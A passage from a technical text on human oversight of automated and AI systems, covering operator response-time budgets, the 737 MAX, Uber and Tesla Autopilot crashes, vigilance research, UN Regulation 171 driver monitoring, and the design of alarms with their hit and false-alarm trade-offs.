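The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a detailed procedure for estimating how long operators need to act. It applies when a plant's safety analysis relies on operators to do something by hand. NRC (2016) expects the plant to list every step, including diagnosis, communication and travel, and to estimate how long each takes. The steps may rely only on alarms and controls that would still work in the accident being analyzed. The plant must also assume the smallest crew allowed on shift, unless it can justify calling in more people and adds the time they need to arrive.

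One acceptable time margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible operator error. If a reactor operator could open the wrong valve and need 4 minutes to discover and correct the mistake, the margin should be 4 minutes. NRC staff look more closely at actions with limited margin, such as less than 30 minutes. For these, the plant has to check its time estimates by at least two methods. Crews then perform the actions in real time on a full simulator. If they fail, NRC advises the plant to consider automation.

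NRC's earlier *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* deals with fires and distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. One success in three attempts shows that an action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

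Much of the difference comes from delays that a rehearsal leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, or noise that drowns out the radio. An expert panel convened for the NRC suggested that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover such uncertainties. The NRC presents this as an illustration, not a rule. If the reactor operator's 7 minutes of noticing, diagnosis and action came from a rehearsal, doubling that time would bring the whole sequence to 17.5 minutes.

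Published response times can also go out of date. The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gives time criteria for deciding whether an operator may perform an action or it must be automatic, according to GlobalSpec. NRC (2016) cautions that the standard's time intervals are based on validation with analogue controls and may not be accurate for digital ones. Working out that an AI controller is confidently wrong is an even less familiar task for operators, so a provider should time people on the actual system.

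### Why an average is not enough

Suppose the five-minute diagnosis in the reactor example is the average for ten operators, eight of whom took 4 minutes and two of whom took 9. The time budget allows at most 6.5 minutes for diagnosis, so two operators in ten would be too late even though the average is within the limit. The probability of failure on demand would be at least 0.2, so the risk reduction factor would be at most 5.

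The safety target determines which value to use instead. The tank described earlier needed protection that fails on at most one demand in 200. If an operator provides that protection, at least 99.5% of responses have to finish in time, so the design value is the 99.5th percentile of the response time. That percentile is still too low, because some operators will respond in time but do the wrong thing.

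The percentile should be taken from the total time for the whole sequence. Adding up the slow values for each step overstates the total if the steps vary independently, because one person is seldom slow at everything. But a confusing situation can slow noticing, diagnosis and action together, which makes very long totals more common than they would be if the steps were independent. Timing people through the complete sequence captures both effects.

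The NRC requires every crew's time plus the margin, not just the average, to be shorter than the time available. This is a much better test, but a few crews are not enough to establish a high percentile of response times. If one response in ten is too slow, six crews will all pass about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of assuming that pilots will respond promptly without testing that assumption under realistic conditions. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional automation with no machine learning. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It could act when only one of two sensors indicated that the main wings were meeting the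 air at too steep an angle.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again 5 seconds later. To end the cycle, the crew had to follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off its electric power and trimming the aircraft by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had assessed the risk. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions, which Boeing based on guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

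- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would take immediate action to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions describe the response as immediate but do not specify a time in seconds. On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determined how strict the design requirements were.

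Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabilizer directly instead of simulating the failures that might cause it to move. So the pilots saw none of the other warnings that a false sensor reading sets off.

On 29 October 2018, the faulty left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered this, extended the flaps for almost two minutes and retracted them again. MCAS then acted more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they did not fully correct. All 189 people on board died.

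On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had similar warnings, plus a general caution alert. The captain began to correct the first nose-down movement about 3 seconds after it ended. After the second, the crew discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder showed brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the power was back on. MCAS acted again 5 seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

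A third crew, flying the Lion Air aircraft on the trip before its crash, had met the same fault and survived. After countering several movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, cut off power to the trim motor and flew on by hand. In the NRC's terms, this shows that the response was feasible but not that it was reliable. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed across the three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions.

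The crews noticed the movement and acted against it quickly, but diagnosis was difficult because they had to pick out the right procedure while several warnings suggested other problems. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off those warnings, so the delay was a likely consequence of the failure rather than a coincidence. In the reactor example, a loss of cooling might similarly set off alarms for pressure and flow. If so, the 3-minute delay belongs in the basic estimate, and the design fails even before a margin is added.

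The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed in a statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. In seven recommendations, the NTSB said the FAA should require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that a failure could produce, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary. The FAA should require the same of manufacturers of other large aircraft certified in the United States, and alert foreign regulators. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond and write those methods into its rules. The FAA should also set design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first, and require aircraft to have such systems.

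A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

### What to do when there is too little time

If the budget does not balance, designers can slow the process, alert the person earlier or make the protection automatic.

Slowing the process gives a person more time to act. If the reactor ran with a weaker mixture that heated up half as fast, it would produce less, but the operator would have about 24 minutes instead of 12. At 1 m/s, the robot would travel at most 2.3 m before stopping, so it would not reach a person standing 3 m away. If that person were walking towards the robot, however, the supervisor would still have only about 1.2 seconds to act.

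An earlier alert helps only if the gap between normal operation and the alarm setting is wide enough. The column that Akintoye and Harrow studied shows how much this gap varies. The last column of the table gives the extra time a person would have if the alarm sounded as soon as the value left its normal level, assuming a constant rate of change.

| Scenario | Normal value | Alarm setting | Limit | Most extra time possible |
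|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor temperature | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C | 45% |
| Column pressure | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 7% |
| Liquid level | 33% | 20% | 5% | 87% |

No alarm setting would make much difference in the pressure scenario. Even in the other two, an alarm set so close to the normal value would go off constantly, so the practical gain is smaller than the table shows.

The remaining choice is automatic protection, which also needs a time margin. Dearden cites a common rule of thumb that automatic devices should respond in less than half the process safety time, though he considers it somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and its years in service.

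Designers can also combine these measures. Suppose a scanner on the robot detects a person at 3 m and applies the brakes within 0.1 seconds, so that the robot stops in 0.9 seconds. At 2 m/s, the robot would stop in time for a person standing still, but not for one walking towards it. If the robot also slows to 1 m/s, it has about 1.2 seconds before it meets the walking person, so it can stop in time in both cases. In the reactor, an automatic valve could start the emergency cooling as soon as the sensor detects the rise in temperature. The operator could then take the full five minutes to find the cause and decide whether to shut the reactor down.

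## Watching a system continuously

The hardest part of an intervention's time budget to estimate is how long a person takes to notice a failure that sets off no alarm. The reactor operator had a sensor to alert them, but someone supervising a system continuously has to find the failure unaided, by keeping in mind what the system should be doing and comparing that with what it does.

Continuous watching is harder when failures are rare. If an AI system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 operating hours and its supervisor is on duty for 1,600 hours a year, the supervisor will encounter such an error about once every six years on average. Until then, careful watching and daydreaming have the same visible result, so the supervisor gets no practice at catching the error and no sign of whether they would.

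### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar operators on British anti-submarine patrols had to watch a screen for hours to spot a faint echo. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants sat alone for two hours in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key. Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the other three.

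Psychologists call the fall in detection during continuous watching the vigilance decrement. If Mackworth's participants were treated as a protective measure, their risk reduction factor would be about 6 in the first half-hour and less than 4 in the last, both too low for SIL 1.

A double jump was over in a moment, whereas a high level in a tank stays visible, so a supervisor who misses it at first may see it on the next look. But Mackworth's participants knew exactly what to look for, and one appeared every two and a half minutes on average. Few supervisors of AI systems have either advantage. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found a similar decline among people who supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

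Researchers disagree about why people get worse at watching a system over time. Some think watching is tiring work that uses up a limited mental resource, while others think it is so dull that the mind wanders. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue for the first explanation in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), partly because people who do such tasks rate the workload as high. The answer matters to designers because it affects whether they should give watchers more rest or more to do.

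### Automation that is usually right

Mackworth's participants had no automation to rely on. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 volunteers a simplified, partly automated flight task on a computer. The volunteers kept a marker on target with a joystick and managed the fuel supply, while an automated system dealt with malfunctions shown on a set of engine gauges. When the automation missed a malfunction, the volunteer had to notice it and correct it by hand.

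For some volunteers, the conventional automation handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers with constant automation caught about 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 82% for those with variable automation.

In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and the difference disappeared. Complacency, here meaning checking a machine less because it seems dependable, showed up when the volunteers had other tasks competing for their attention. A plant owner who gives the tank's overseer paperwork for the quiet hours recreates the condition in which the volunteers did badly.

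Even these volunteers faced far more failures than most overseers will. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested people with only one failure in a half-hour session. Fewer people noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

*Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) objects to the word "complacency" because missed failures alone do not prove that a person was careless. It argues that someone with several tasks should only rarely check a machine that rarely fails, and will then miss some failures even with the best possible division of attention. This is a good reason not to blame the overseer, but it makes the designer's problem harder, because training people to be more diligent will not remove these misses.

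### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about conventional process control, argues that designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something unforeseen happens. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand gradually loses the skill to do so, along with the detailed picture of its current state that hand control provided. The operator has to watch for failures instead, although vigilance research indicated that even a motivated person can't attend to a nearly eventless display for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the largest investment in operator training.

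Better automation can make a supervised system less safe overall. Suppose a system mishandles 1 in 100 hazardous situations, and its supervisor catches 82% of those errors. About 1.8 in 1,000 situations end in harm. The maker then halves the error rate to 1 in 200, but the supervisor now trusts the system more and catches only 33% of errors. Harm rises to about 3.4 in 1,000. The error rates are invented and the two detection rates come from the gauge experiment, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. If the maker cut errors to 1 in 1,000, harm would fall to about 0.7 in 1,000, even with the less attentive supervisor.

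In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, but the pilots did worse at keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. A supervisor needs these skills most, because they come before any movement of the controls.

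*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combines the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance but worsened people's performance when the automation failed, particularly if it had been choosing actions as well as supplying information. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports no such trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators. Trained crews with procedures and colleagues may be less vulnerable than laboratory volunteers, so a provider should be careful about assuming that the effect would be as large in a professional control room.

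The best recent evidence on skill comes from doctors who use AI. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. But if AI caused even half of it, skill can fade within months, faster than most retraining schedules assume.

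Unlike Bainbridge's operators, people supervising an AI system that drifts may find that what they have learned about where the model goes wrong is out of date after the model or its surroundings change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this change over time among the new challenges for oversight, along with opaque models and systems that act on their own over many steps. The paper describes the conditions for effective oversight as "yet to be understood", but it warns that poor design can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so.

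### The Uber crash in Tempe

Drivers using driver assistance and operators testing automated cars do this kind of supervision on public roads. The Uber crash described earlier involved a paid test operator whose main job was to watch. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

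| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system first detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly, and each change discards her earlier movements |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
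| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. The design relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system gave no warning until the delay ended. The car had been travelling at about 72 km/h and hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

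The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and spent roughly a third of the drive looking away from the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency.

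Uber had weakened the protection by cutting the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. Its managers also rarely checked the recordings from a camera that could have shown them what the operator was doing. She could form a habit of looking away because, for most of the drive, doing so had no consequence that anyone noticed.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages and only listening to the programme. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

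### The Autopilot investigation

Far more people supervise Tesla's Autopilot, and they are untrained. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At the time of the crashes under investigation, it checked for a driver mainly by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened an investigation on 13 August 2021. NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* attributes the investigation to an accumulation of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene about 8 seconds before impact on average. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, which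 was its measure of engagement, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Four of the eleven had received no attention warning during that period of Autopilot use.

The full investigation covered 956 reported crashes between 2018 and August 2023, a period that InsideEVs gives. NHTSA set aside more than half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash was not relevant, as IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports. Quartz puts the number that remained at 467. NHTSA sorted them into three groups:

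- 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
- 145 in which the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- 111 in which the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road.

The first group comes closest to a pure failure to watch the system. Across the investigation, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what the system could do.

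NHTSA's crash figures cannot be used to calculate how often drivers fail to catch an Autopilot error, because they leave out the times a driver intervened and prevented a crash. The crashes do show that drivers repeatedly failed to intervene in time to avoid hazards that had been in plain view for several seconds.

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all its models with any version of Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the company accepted in the filing that the system's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances. The remedy for more than 2 million cars was a software update with more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver.

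NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes of updated cars, its own preliminary tests, and Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. These are reasons for doubt, but NHTSA did not present them as a finding that the update had failed. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different investigation, into the more capable system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

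### How UN Regulation 171 checks the driver

In Europe and many other places outside the United States, a similar system needs approval under rules that require checks on the driver's eyes as well as the hands. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), entered into force on 22 September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed continuously while the driver remains responsible. Its introduction gives a short version of Bainbridge's argument: as the system gets better, the driver is likely to trust it more and may supervise it less.

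The system must track the driver's gaze direction and may also use head position. A driver counts as visually disengaged when looking away from every area relevant to driving. The instrument panel does not count as one of these areas. The original version sets these deadlines for the system to respond at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Seconds since the driver looked away | Latest required response | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
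|---|---|---|
| 5 | A request to look at the road | 180 m |
| 8 | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 290 m |
| 13 | An alert telling the driver to take over the steering at once | 470 m |
| 18 | The system begins to bring the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

The time limits are longer when a driver lets go of the wheel. The system must give a visual request within 5 seconds, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is still looking at the road. It must add sound or vibration within another 10 seconds, and begin the stopping manoeuvre within 10 more. If prolonged inattention has caused the system to begin such a stop more than once, the driver must not be able to switch the system on again for the rest of the trip.

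These times suit a driver who has fallen asleep or become absorbed in a phone, but they offer little protection against a hazard that appears during a single long glance. In Tempe, the operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact, so a system that waited the full 5 seconds would have sounded its first request about 1 second before impact, when she looked up anyway. Such a system would have helped if repeated warnings earlier in the drive had broken her habit of looking down.

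A driver can also satisfy the rule with a glance at the road of only 200 milliseconds, the minimum that counts as re-engagement. UNECE therefore requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short glances away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but lets them choose the exact strategy.

### What the 02 series changed

Amendments have steadily expanded what the car may do under this supervision. The earlier 01 series made it possible to approve systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly in the world, to get such a system approved under the regulation.

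GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that the countries that apply the regulation adopted the 02 series in June 2026. The series also lets the system start manoeuvres by itself on roads other than motorways, and when it is not asking for hands on the wheel. The summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) also lists stronger monitoring of disengagement, new warning strategies and compulsory reporting of safety-critical events. Under the version described in ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a car can overtake without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere, including in towns. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, opposed the change.

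Under the first version, the driver commanded or confirmed each manoeuvre, so the car stayed in its lane if the driver was inattentive. For overtaking, the driver now supervises the system continuously instead of approving each manoeuvre.

A late proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also defined "highway-like" roads as divided roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more and no level junctions or marked crossings. Pedestrians and cyclists may still use them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the final edits before the vote added these roads to one provision and set 1 September 2029 as the date from which countries may refuse certain older approvals.

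Little evidence supported the expansion. When the working party met in January 2026, China asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway supported the better driver monitoring but feared that combining hands-off driving with system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to automated driving. The evidence from Tempe and Autopilot supports this concern, because the driver has less to do but must still catch every error.

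### Eyes on the road and attention

Driver monitoring measures where the eyes point, how the head is turned and whether the hands touch the wheel. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation that such monitoring "is currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Consumer tests rely on similar signs. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) measures long distraction by how long the driver's gaze is off the road, and the manufacturer declares the threshold. The accompanying protocol, *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026), gives visual inattentiveness as an example of a lapse in focus that the driver can reverse at once.

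Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene when an assistance system does not respond to a hazard. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable but imperfect system on a test track. At the end of the drive, the system did not respond to an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many of them had expected the car to deal with it. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand did not prevent these crashes.

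Those 21 drivers saw the object but did not realise that they needed to act, so no eye tracker could have identified them from their gaze. The 28% figure comes from a single event on a closed track and should not be treated as a rate for public roads. The result still means that a provider can't use compliance with gaze monitoring as proof that an overseer will intervene.

Gaze monitoring still has value because a driver looking at a phone has almost no chance of seeing an obstacle. ETSC is right that looking towards the road does not guarantee that the driver is ready, but this is a stronger reason to add other protection than to drop the eye tracker.

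Drivers also adapt to the monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2024), an American research body, followed 14 people who together drove about 12,000 miles using Autopilot and received almost 3,900 attention warnings. They soon learned to respond before a warning escalated. But over the following weeks they spent more time looking away or doing other things between warnings, because they had learned from the warnings how long they could ignore the road.

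### Shorter watches and active tasks

Mackworth also found that when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their detection stayed close to the level of the first half-hour. This schedule prevents the decline but leaves the initial 16% of misses. EU aviation security law normally limits cabin baggage screeners to 20 minutes of examining X-ray images at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes of other work or rest.

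How long someone should watch a system before taking a break depends on the task. *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found that professional baggage screeners' detection stayed stable over a full hour. Screeners decide whether to clear each bag, which may hold their attention better than waiting for a pointer to jump, as Mackworth's participants did. A supervisor who makes no decisions for most of a shift is more like Mackworth's participants, so it is safer to assume that watches should be shorter until the deployer has tested the actual job.

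Giving the person some of the work back can also help. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) used the gauge task again and returned the engine gauges to manual control for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Once the automation was back on, these volunteers caught more of its failures than those who had relied on it throughout. The tank operator could similarly fill by hand for part of each shift. This would also maintain the manual skill that Bainbridge worried operators would lose, though it would expose the plant to ordinary human errors during those periods.

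The activity has to involve the system under supervision. Games or paperwork would keep the operator awake, but the 1993 experiment suggests that competing tasks make operators more likely to miss failures. A better activity is predicting the level at the end of each transfer, because the operator can then notice an error when the actual level differs from the prediction. Planted test failures serve a similar purpose and also measure the operator's detection rate.

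Drivers cannot use most of these remedies. Nobody relieves them after half an hour, and a car can't safely plant obstacles in the road to keep them alert. ETSC's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* says that driver education does not prepare drivers for prolonged monitoring. The more dependable measures for driver assistance are therefore built into the vehicle, such as emergency braking that works independently of the driver. UN Regulation 171 requires an advanced emergency braking system in every car it covers and does not allow the assistance system to suppress the emergency braking.

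## Responding to alarms

Unlike a driver, who has to keep watching the road, many overseers can do other work until an alarm sounds. This spares them long, uneventful monitoring, and a machine can check every output without lapses in attention. Automated warnings are essential for these overseers, because they will not notice a failure that raises no alarm, though Gaube and colleagues treat such warnings as an optional aid to oversight.

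### Where an alarm can come from

Suppose the AI system that fills the tank now estimates the liquid level from camera images. Five kinds of monitor could call the operator.

| Source of the alarm | Example at the tank | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostics | The camera stops sending images | Wrong estimates from a working camera |
| Inputs outside the intended operating conditions | The image is darker than any in the training data | Wrong estimates from ordinary-looking images |
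| The model's own uncertainty | Confidence in the estimate falls below a set limit | Confident errors |
| Disagreement with a second channel | The estimate differs from a float gauge by more than 5 cm | Errors that both channels share |
| Limits on physical variables | The liquid reaches a switch near the top | Errors that push no measured variable past its limit, such as filling with the wrong liquid |

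Hardware diagnostics are the most mature of these, but they detect only malfunctions, so they would have reported nothing in the Uber crash in Tempe.

Checks on the inputs work well for conditions that designers can list and measure, such as light or temperature. Images that are unusual in a way nobody listed are harder to recognise. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, as more typical than those of animals and vehicles.

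A model's confidence score has a similar weakness. A classifier usually divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so an object that belongs to none of them can still get a high score for one. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune generated patterns that were meaningless to people but that a network labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. Other methods, such as comparing the predictions of several separately trained networks, work better. But *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that uncertainty estimates generally became less reliable as the data differed more from the training data, which is when an overseer most needs them.

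The first three monitors all miss confident errors on ordinary-looking inputs. If the model learned from its training images to mistake a stain on the tank wall for the liquid surface, it can misread the level even when the camera is working, the image is normal and the model's confidence is high. Only evidence from outside the model can expose the error.

A second channel provides such evidence if it fails in different ways from the first. Knight and Leveson tested this with conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. The versions rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks trained on the same images are likely to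 have even more failures in common. A float gauge is a better second channel for the camera because a stain cannot affect it.

Physical limits do not depend on the model, but they give a later warning. Suppose the tank is 200 cm deep and the AI's estimate sticks at 100 cm while the real level rises by 2 cm a minute. The comparison with the float gauge sets off an alarm after two and a half minutes, leaving the operator more than 47 minutes before the tank overflows. An alarm set at a physical limit of 180 cm sounds after 40 minutes, leaving the operator 10 minutes.

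Unstable output can also be a warning sign. In Tempe, a monitor that counted how often the software reclassified the pedestrian could have alerted the operator several seconds before the car did. Whether the monitor would have been usable depends on how often classifications change on an uneventful drive.

### Hits and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a monitor separates failures from normal operation. The hit rate is the share of real failures that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that set it off. When failures are rare, nearly all alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because that rate is a share of correct outputs, not of alarms.

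In an invented example, an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are dangerous failures. Its monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

- Real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- False alarms: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 / 5,090 = 1.9%, or about 1 in 54

If the system takes 30 days to produce these outputs, an alarm sounds about every eight and a half minutes. Improving the AI makes each alarm less likely to be real. With 10 failures instead of 100 and the same monitor, only about 1 alarm in 527 is real.

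Engineers can reduce the false alarms by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the monitor then misses more failures. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives a way to calculate the exchange. Assume that the monitor gives each output a score, and that the scores of failures and of correct outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"):

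d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. For this monitor, d′ = 1.645 − (−1.645) = 3.29. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Total alarms | Real alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5,090 | 95 (1 in 54) | 5 |
| 0.5% | 76% | 576 | 76 (1 in 8) | 24 |
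| 0.1% | 58% | 158 | 58 (1 in 3) | 42 |

Only a better monitor, with a higher d′, can reduce false alarms and missed failures together.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The first row of the table looks safest only if the overseer investigates all 5,090 alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had student volunteers work on a demanding computer task while alarms sounded, and varied the share of alarms that were real. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to that share, so when half the alarms were real, they responded to about half of all the alarms.

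If overseers in the invented example behaved the same way and chose at random which alarms to answer, they would catch about 2 of the 100 failures at the first threshold, 10 at the second and 21 at the third. They would therefore catch the most failures at the threshold where the monitor misses the most. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the alarm reliabilities the experiment tested, and a real overseer can often look at other evidence before deciding. Still, they show why a provider can't choose a threshold from the monitor's hit rate alone.

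False alarms and missed failures affect people differently. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for assuming all is well when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that an alarm prone to misses mainly reduced reliance, so people checked the equipment more and did worse at their other task. An alarm prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

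Nurses at a children's hospital also responded more slowly to alarms from conventional patient monitors when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). In intensive care, 87% of the alarms needed no action, as did 99% on the ward. The study was observational, so a busy shift may explain some of the delay.

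Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alarms. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined almost 500 warnings of possible collisions at five American control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. They had often begun to redirect the aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers follow the traffic continuously and can check an alert against their screens, whereas an overseer who has been doing other work may need several minutes to check whether an alarm is real.

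### What the alarm standards require

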